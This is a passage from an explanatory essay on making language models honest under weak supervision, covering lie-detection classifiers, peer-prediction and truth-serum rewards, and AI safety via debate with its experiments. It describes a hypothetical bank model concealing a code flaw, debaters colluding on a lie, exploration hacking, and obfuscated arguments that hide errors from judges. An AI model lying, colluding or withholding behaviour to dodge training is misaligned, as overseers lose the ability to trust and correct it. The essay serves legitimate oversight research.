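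The researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to lie or be honest and collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers. They fitted the classifier to 70 per cent of these and tested it on the rest. It separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on new subjects, and it also worked on several versions of GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned to lie. In role-played situations where lying served a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, its AUROC was 0.76. On wrong answers that agreed with a user's suggestion, its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.74 when the classifier used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves.

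Asking "Did you just lie?" failed because GPT-3.5 never admitted it. The less direct questions seem to have worked largely by detecting a tendency to *keep* lying. The classifier's scores correlated strongly with how likely the model was to lie in its next replies, and it could miss a lie if the model was going to be truthful afterwards. A model that lies only about one flaw might therefore go undetected, although the classifier did well on models instructed to lie about a single topic.

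This method doesn't avoid P4, because fitting it requires known lies and choosing a threshold requires more labelled answers. The hope was that easy lies produced on request would be enough. Later tests by Cooney and colleagues count against this. They fitted a new version of the classifier to each model, but its median AUROC still fell from 0.93 on prompted lies to 0.62 on their trained organisms.

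Answers to follow-up questions can also reveal things other than lying. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) used them to predict how well models would perform, and found that even unrelated pieces of text brought out some useful information. So if a classifier finds a consistent difference in the answers, dishonesty may not be the cause.

### Paying one answer for predicting another

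Economists have tried to make honesty profitable when nobody can check the facts. In *peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's. If this worked for language models, the engineer could reward honesty without knowing what any model believed, which would contradict P2.

Suppose half of a set of programs are flawed, and two models each reach the right verdict on a program 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They reach the same verdict with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Each model reports "flawed" or "safe", and receives

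ln [P(other's report, given this report) / P(other's report)]

If the scorer assumes that both models report honestly, matching reports earn ln(0.68/0.5), or about 0.31, and conflicting reports earn ln(0.32/0.5), or about −0.45.

| What the models do | Average payment to each |
|---|---|
| Both report their verdicts | 0.07 |
| One reports its verdict, the other the opposite | −0.21 |
| Both report the opposite of their verdicts | 0.07 |
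| Both always say "safe" | 0.31 |

Honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If one model finds a flaw, the other has probably found it too, so reporting it gives the best expected score, provided the other model is honest. Always saying "safe" is also an equilibrium, since a model that changed its answer alone would score −0.45 instead of 0.31. Both models score higher this way than by being honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same weakness in the 2005 method, where uninformative equilibria can score at least as well as the truthful one.

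The scorer could remove this advantage by accounting for the fact that every report is "safe". It would then assign "safe" a probability of 1 in advance, and the reward would fall to ln(1/1), which is zero.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, gets the necessary expectations from the respondents. Each one answers the question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The payment is

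ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share) + prediction score

The average is a geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms. The prediction score is the sum, over all possible answers, of

actual share × ln(this respondent's predicted share / actual share)

It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The first term pays for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

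This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. In the code example, with a large group of models, a model that finds a flaw predicts that 68 per cent will say "flawed", while one that finds none predicts 32 per cent. If the program is flawed, 80 per cent say so, and the average prediction is about 58.5 per cent. The answer "flawed" then scores about 0.31 on the first term, and "safe" scores about −0.62. If the program is safe, the two scores swap.

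A model that finds a flaw assigns an 80 per cent probability to the program being flawed. If it reports the flaw, the expected score for its answer is 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62, or about 0.13. If it says "safe", the expected score is about −0.43. In a large group, its answer barely affects its prediction score, so honesty earns the highest expected score when the others are honest.

If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the first term is ln(1/1) and the whole payment is zero. Unlike the simpler rule, the serum therefore doesn't reward this kind of agreement. But if all respondents report the opposite of what they think, and predict accordingly, they earn exactly as much as if they were all honest.

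### Scoring and training language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to written answers. A separate language model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another model's answer. The second answer earns a score for making the first easier to predict.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well. They suggest that a weak expert does better here because it can't work out the answer alone and relies on what it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more.

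The results depended heavily on the expert and the subject. In one test, the correlation between an expert's scores and whether answers were correct was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theorems show that a model has no incentive to deceive if the others are honest, but they don't cover collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored better in some of the cases where most participants were deceptive.

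Another experiment used the truth serum to reduce *sycophancy*, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each question from one small model and treated each as coming from a separate respondent. On 100 true/false test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The reward did not rely on correct answers and, according to the theory behind it, favours the model's own belief.

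That comes close to what P2 rules out, but it works only if the samples disagree. Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each sample follows the user with some fixed probability and otherwise reports what the model holds to be true. If every sample denies the flaw and predicts that the others will too, they all score zero, which gives the model no push to change. Two of the training runs collapsed into a single answer this way. Reversed answers also score the same as honest ones, so the method has to start with a model that is already mostly honest.

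The experiment also departed from the theory by asking the model to predict how many people would answer "true", rather than how many of the 64 samples would. The researchers suspect that the benefit came mainly from rewarding rarer answers more, since a simpler scheme without predictions produced the same benefit.

Other reward rules have the same problem with reversed answers. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models according to a table of how often each combination of their answers occurs. The two code reviewers both say "flawed" 34 per cent of the time, both say "safe" 34 per cent of the time, and disagree in each of the two possible ways 16 per cent of the time. The table's *determinant* is 0.34² − 0.16², or 0.09. If one model reverses all its answers, the determinant becomes −0.09, but the expected reward depends on its square, which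 stays the same. A model that always says "safe" makes the determinant zero.

A harder problem for the engineer is that models can agree about something other than the truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that peer prediction can't reliably secure honesty when participants can coordinate on some feature that is easy to observe. For language models, that feature could be the engineer's likely verdict. If she would pass half the programs, two evaluation simulators that predict her verdicts perfectly will always agree. A scorer that has learned this pattern gives them ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69 each, compared with 0.07 for the honest pair. A lone simulator among honest models would score worse, but training usually changes all copies of a model together.

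Gao and colleagues found that occasionally checking reports against a trusted evaluator's gave stronger guarantees than many peer-prediction schemes, and needed fewer such checks than those schemes did. The engineer at the bank could run these checks on flaws she had planted, but not on the flaw she can't recognise.

### Does lying get harder as questions multiply?

A defender of consistency checks can reply that every extra question gives a lying model another chance to contradict itself. If the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so on each question, it has a 63 per cent chance of contradicting itself at least once in 100 questions and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Copies of a model can keep answering without fatigue, so the engineer could ask thousands of questions.

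But honest models contradict themselves too. If an honest model slips on 0.5 per cent of questions, it has a 78 per cent chance of at least one slip in 300, so a single contradiction is weak evidence of lying. With 10,000 questions, she would expect about 100 contradictions from the liar and 50 from the honest model, which is a clear difference. But to interpret it, she has to know roughly how often each kind of model slips on questions like these. Measuring that requires known cases of lying and honesty, so P4 applies again.

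The difference could also shrink as models improve. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 on all four forecasting checks, and Fluri and colleagues found that having Leela search eight times as many positions reduced its contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But they also found up to nine times as many failures by searching for them deliberately as by testing at random, so better questions may offset some of the improvement.

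How hard a lie is to maintain depends on what else it affects. Suppose the flaw makes payments fail on 29 February. The engineer can ask the model what the program will do with a particular payment on that date, then run the program. The model has to reveal the failure or make a prediction that she can prove wrong. More questions of this kind make the lie harder to maintain, because she can check the answers against facts the model doesn't control.

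If nobody at the bank knows how to trigger the flaw, the model can answer each question as though the reviewers were right about the code. It doesn't have to invent more and more details and remember them, because what the reviewers already believe is a fairly coherent cover story. An honest model that had missed the flaw could give exactly the same answers, in which case no number of questions would distinguish the two models.

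## The argument that honest debaters win

A lying model can keep its answers consistent by agreeing with whatever the reviewers already believe about the code. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for exposing the first model's lies. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### The rules of the game

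1. Two models, usually copies of the same one, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which model said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Neither model has to defend a falsehood, because both are allowed to give the same answer. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen wrongly if she had stopped earlier. But she only has to follow one line of argument until neither side can change her mind again, and doesn't need a list of everything that matters about the two places.

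The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a model that lies gives its opponent an easy win, and both models do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat whether the assumption holds as an empirical question, and the answer could vary by setting.

### How a dispute narrows to one step

Suppose a company made eight payments: £12, £7, £30, £5, £18, £9, £22 and £14. They add up to £117. Alice claims the total is £127, because she recorded the sixth payment as £19. The judge has time to add two numbers and look at one invoice.

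| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Payments 1 to 8 total £127 | 1 to 4 total £54, 5 to 8 total £73 | 5 to 8 |
| Payments 5 to 8 total £73 | 5 and 6 total £37, 7 and 8 total £36 | 5 and 6 |
| Payments 5 and 6 total £37 | 5 was £18, 6 was £19 | 6 |

The judge looks up the sixth invoice, finds £9, and Bob wins. Alice's two parts have to add up to her claim, so whenever the claim is false, at least one part is false too. If she had given the right total and split it correctly, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute. With about a million payments, the procedure takes 20 rounds, and the judge still looks at only one invoice. Bob has much more work to do, because he needs the correct subtotals to know which half to dispute.

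Irving and colleagues use a similar procedure to count prime numbers, and they generalise it with *complexity theory*, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In the table below, an amount of time or memory is "reasonable" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An unreasonable amount might double with every extra symbol.

| Who helps the judge | What she can settle | Example |
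|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions she can work out in a reasonable time (the class P) | Is this number prime? |
| One adviser | Questions whose answer he can prove with something she can check in a reasonable time (NP) | Is there a timetable without clashes? |
| Two debaters | Questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (PSPACE) | How many primes have at most 1,000 digits? |

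With one adviser, the judge says yes if *some* statement convinces her. With two debaters and two turns, she says yes if Alice can make some statement that convinces the judge *whatever* Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "some" or "whatever". Computer scientists expect each class in the table to be larger than the one above, though nobody has proved it.

The result assumes that the judge checks each final step correctly, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. On precisely defined mathematical problems, however, a single adviser can match two debaters if the judge may ask random questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this fails in general when the problem depends on human judgements that nobody can write down as a formula. Competition between debaters can overcome this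 limitation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-adviser methods for problems that include such judgements.

### Why this would deny P2

According to P2, an evaluator who can't check a fact has to recognise what the model believes about it. A debate judge only has to recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a debate might work for software. One model writes the code, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it. The opponent objects to one step of the trace, where the code calls a library (a collection of ready-made functions). The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the system runs a different version. An engineer can look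 up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate could also remove the advantage of an evaluation simulator. A debater that calls the code safe because the engineer thinks so will lose if an opponent can change her mind. But the reward still depends on her final verdict, so debate is a form of training for truth.

### Errors that neither side can find

Bob won the dispute about the payments because he could tell which half was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose error neither side can locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

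One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but no known method could find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into "there are none below X" and "there are none above X". He chooses X so that the two parts seem equally likely. His opponent knows that at least one part is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can make the same kind of objection, claiming that the proof behind the test contains an error somewhere.

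A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument. But Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems, and as far as they could tell, it was possible to construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying. They also give a general recipe in logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a claim A that neither debater can settle, and assert two things:

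- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, whether or not A is true. The dishonest debater can defend each with another undecided claim, which gives four statements with one false, then eight with one false, and so on. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 statements is false. The honest debater can say only that each has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

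An honest argument with 1,024 correct steps can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is sound, the other says that it contains an error somewhere, and every step she checks is correct. The objector is lying only if the argument is sound. If the judge can't check enough steps, she has to work out which debater is sincere, so P2 applies again.

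Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity terms, debaters with realistic computing power can settle only roughly the same problems as one adviser who writes out a complete proof.

The flaw in the bank's code is an easier case in one respect, because the model knows where it is, so a copy would know too and could point to it. Obfuscation matters more when the models can tell that something is wrong but can't find it, or when they rightly think the code is safe but have no short proof.

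### Writing out every step

In *doubly-efficient debate*, proposed in 2023, the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed regardless of the argument's length.

Suppose the case for the bank's code takes a million steps, each simple enough for a person to check. One model writes them all out. Its opponent objects to the first wrong step, and the engineer checks that step. The first model can't hide an error inside a large claim, because the argument contains only small ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using this approach for contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A person would read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

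This works only if the model can produce the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of many things they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. Some of that confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. A model that spots flawed code in the same way might be unable to write out its reasons, or might need billions of steps to do so.

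### Giving probabilities instead of locating the error

*Prover-estimator debate*, from 2025, keeps the narrowing procedure but doesn't require the opponent to know where an error is.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, both separately and in combination.
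4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check.

The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly identifies the direction of that error, and loses if it gets the direction wrong. It can also earn rewards for spotting that the estimator's probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those in the previous round. At the start, the prover earns more if the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

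Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from the later rounds, and it has already lost the initial reward because the estimator rated the original claim as false.

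A dishonest estimator could use the same probabilities against an honest prover whose ten subclaims are all true. The estimator would be completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so the prover would have no large error to expose. The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the subclaims. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of changing.

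| The conclusion requires | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| All ten subclaims to be true, and they are | 10 |
| A majority of 90 studies to support it, and 60 do | 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies to support it, and 50 do | 50 |

In the middle row, 15 of the 60 supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random 15 were wrong, each of the 60 would have a one in four chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. In the bottom row, one wrong study would be enough to remove the majority.

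The protocol rejects even a true claim if the prover has no stable argument for it. This makes debate less useful but doesn't let false claims through. An argument that code has no flaw is naturally unstable, because a single flaw refutes it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them doesn't defeat the argument.

Their theorem says that a good enough estimator exists, and that it needs only moderately more computation than the prover. But the procedure that constructs this estimator in the proof uses the true answers, so nobody can run it in practice, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. The computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers the average over many questions,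 not each one. (An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later corrected it.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol that removes some of these limits. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument, ρ, and she loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice has lied about the 90 studies, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one from the 60 she cited.

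Over d rounds, the judge's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With five rounds and a ρ of 4, that is one in 1,024, so the judge would need about 3,070 debates for a 95 per cent chance. Checking every branch would take 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, judgements. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and following the protocol honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Verifying very delicate arguments therefore takes a lot of human judgement under any such protocol.

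### What else has to hold

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They call the agent honest if its answers are correct, so their argument concerns truthfulness. It has four main claims:

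1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. Close to equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes.
3. Its error rate stays low after the company starts using it.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The first claim could fail if training cycles instead of settling on honesty. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, and then become easy to beat by lying. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes but not always prevents this.

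Training could also fail if the debaters collude. The rewards are meant to discourage this, since one model's gain is the other's loss. Rewarding both models whenever they seemed honest would remove that protection, because both could gain by agreeing on a lie. But opposed rewards can't reinforce behaviour that the models never try. Suppose two copies of the bank's model collude to keep the flaw secret, and each mentions it in only one debate in a million. Over 100,000 debates, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that a given copy will mention it even once, so training may never reinforce disclosure.

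Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep the prover fixed and train its opponent further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the prover wasn't holding back.

The second claim depends on the judge. As with other evaluators, the main danger is systematic error, which a debater can learn to exploit. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If the engineer is sure that a library is safe, an opponent may fail to convince her otherwise, even with a sound argument that both models accept. Developers can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. Experiments have found that debate can improve judges' accuracy, mainly when the debaters have information that the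 judges lack.

A judge who sees only the last subclaim can also miss a debater using one word in two senses earlier on, such as "safe" to mean "passes the tests" in one place and "has no flaws" in another. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is *cross-examination*. They save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, and later let its opponent ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which branch the debate has followed, so it can't adjust its definition to fit that branch. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include this safeguard.

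For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates about the agent's answers and actions after release, and continuing to train it on the results. The fourth claim limits where the agent can work. In their scenario, it runs in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company resets perhaps every 12 hours. An agent that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong will give about 20 wrong answers in 20,000. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that each error does as much harm as possible. Twenty bad answers might be tolerable in the research setting, but at the bank a single lie about the payments code could do unacceptable harm.

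They don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for concentrating on justifying systems after they have been developed. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards.

### Answers outside a debate

Irving and colleagues expected that developers could hold debates during training and then use the models' opening answers without a debate. This assumes that a model answers the same way whether or not anyone will challenge it. A model could learn to be truthful in debates and still lie to a customer when there is no opponent. Buhl and colleagues' plan to continue the debates depends less on honesty carrying over to other settings, but still depends on it. The plan also requires that the agent be unable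 to do serious harm between rounds of training.

Even debating every answer would leave out some questions about the model itself. If the bank's model had a hidden aim that it would act on only when nobody could find out, a debate about that aim might never reach a fact the engineer could check. Irving and colleagues make the same point by noting that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the result.

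They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, which they think would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A copy of the bank's model might recognise the hidden aim in the activations, but the engineer would see only numbers. A validated probe could give her a final step to check, but P4 makes such a probe hard to obtain. Without one, she has to decide which model is lying with only their claims to go on.

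## Debate experiments with people and models

In a typical debate experiment, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question with two possible answers, and the experimenters count how often a judge picks the right one. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser. In many studies, the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

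Studies often merge three questions:

- Does debate help the judge? Answering this takes a comparison with the same kind of judge working alone or with one adviser.
- Does the honest side win more often as debaters improve? This takes debaters of different strengths.
- Does training on debate make models more honest outside it? This takes trained models, tested when no opponent will reply.

When identical debaters argue for assigned answers, the judge's accuracy is also the honest side's win rate, so readers can easily confuse helping the judge with favouring honesty. If an engineer would score 60 per cent alone and 80 per cent after watching a debate, the debate helps her a great deal. But if she scored 90 per cent with weaker debaters, better debaters are making it easier to lie.

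### Questions about a hidden text

Early experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people who hadn't read the full passage an argument for a right answer and an argument for a wrong one, but the arguments didn't help. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counterarguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

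Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired skilled human debaters who could read the passage, while the judges saw only what the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. Debate stopped being effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got good results with model debaters. When the judges could not see the passage, debate raised the accuracy of weaker model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent.

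### Missing information and missing ability

Judges in these experiments could have answered many of the questions themselves if they had been able to read the passage. One accurate quotation can give them the information they lack, and a program can check the quotation against the passage. The engineer at the bank, however, already has all the code and can't see what is wrong with it, so quoting the faulty line helps her only if she can understand why it is dangerous.

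Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding information from a judge leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. A judge who reasons as well as the debaters can notice when an argument doesn't follow, but one who reasons much worse might accept it even with all the evidence available. Success with a hidden text therefore doesn't show that debate would work when the debaters reason much better than the judge.

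The two kinds of gap overlap, though. If the flaw is easy to understand once somebody points to it, its location is just missing information, which a truthful debater can supply. A hidden text also makes the judge's task harder than the engineer's in one way, because she can't check anything the debaters leave out, while the engineer can run the code.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But on tasks without a text hidden from the judge, debate didn't do significantly better than having the judge answer the question directly.

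That makes random consultancy a weak comparison. If the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes him will be right only half the time, so debate can beat consultancy without improving on what the judge could do alone. *Open consultancy* is a fairer comparison, because the adviser argues for the answer he thinks is right.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with a baseline called open consultancy. In the baseline, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, the same strong model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the solution and why. They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct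 and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
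| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The small changes in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues noticed that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

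Where debate did help, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This kind of improvement is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the gain came from one independent critique. The result supports having a critic, but it is little evidence about the long exchanges that the theory relies on for large arguments.

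Models may not need to compete to help the judge either. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak model judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when two stronger models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. However, rewarding models for agreeing would encourage them to collude.

### People who start with a false belief

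Judges often have opinions before a debate begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using judges who held mainstream or sceptical views and couldn't see the scientific sources. Debate did better than consultancy with these judges too.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people and several models about ten scientific and technological topics. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experimenters didn't hide a text from the judges. The model judges in this table had no instructions to adopt a particular belief.

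| Judge | What the judge read | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but the group that read debates started below 50 per cent, so its accuracy would probably have risen if everyone had guessed the second time. Its final percentage corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 9 per cent of the time. Debate seems to have weakened some false beliefs, but the result is less convincing evidence that it led people to the truth.

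Most of the models probably knew the facts from pretraining, which could also explain their results. Debate had little to add, and the false side had a chance to talk them out of a correct answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and least when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. They also acknowledge that no outside experts verified the statements.

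When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after the debate, weighting them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among copies of one model was less reliable. In panels of three, a lone judge was more likely to abandon a right answer (25.8 per cent of the time) than to correct a wrong one (17.7 per cent). When the panel contained different models, a lone judge was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

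### Persuasion without better evidence

Training will reward style if judges respond to it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 369 people who judged debates about four detective stories they hadn't read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, heavier in jargon, based on a logical fallacy, or anchored to an early impression.

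The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This happened whether that side was right or wrong. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, because few people judged each one.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so typical bad rhetoric might have less effect. This choice is reasonable for a stress test, because training would also select arguments that sway the judge. A bigger limitation is that they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, when in a live debate the opponent could have pointed out the fallacy.

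Models can be persuasive when no opposing debater answers them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and stood to win up to £1,000, moved people's agreement with a policy position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

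The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Long replies may contain more claims than a judge can check.

A defender of debate can reply that these were one-sided conversations. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can answer with just as many facts, so the important question is whether truth gives either side an advantage. The experiment couldn't measure that advantage because most of the policy positions had no correct answer. The experiment is closer to consultancy, and it shows how much a judge could lose if the second debater were missing, much weaker or colluding.

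*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether arguing for the truth is an advantage. When people had little confidence in their initial answers, models were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Falsehoods did relatively worse against people who were already confident of the truth. The advantage of arguing for the truth was also smaller for models than for human persuaders. These were again conversations with a single persuader, so they don't show that debate fails. They do suggest that an unsure judge can't count much on falsehoods being harder to defend, and would have to rely on the opposing debater.

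### Does the honest side gain as debaters improve?

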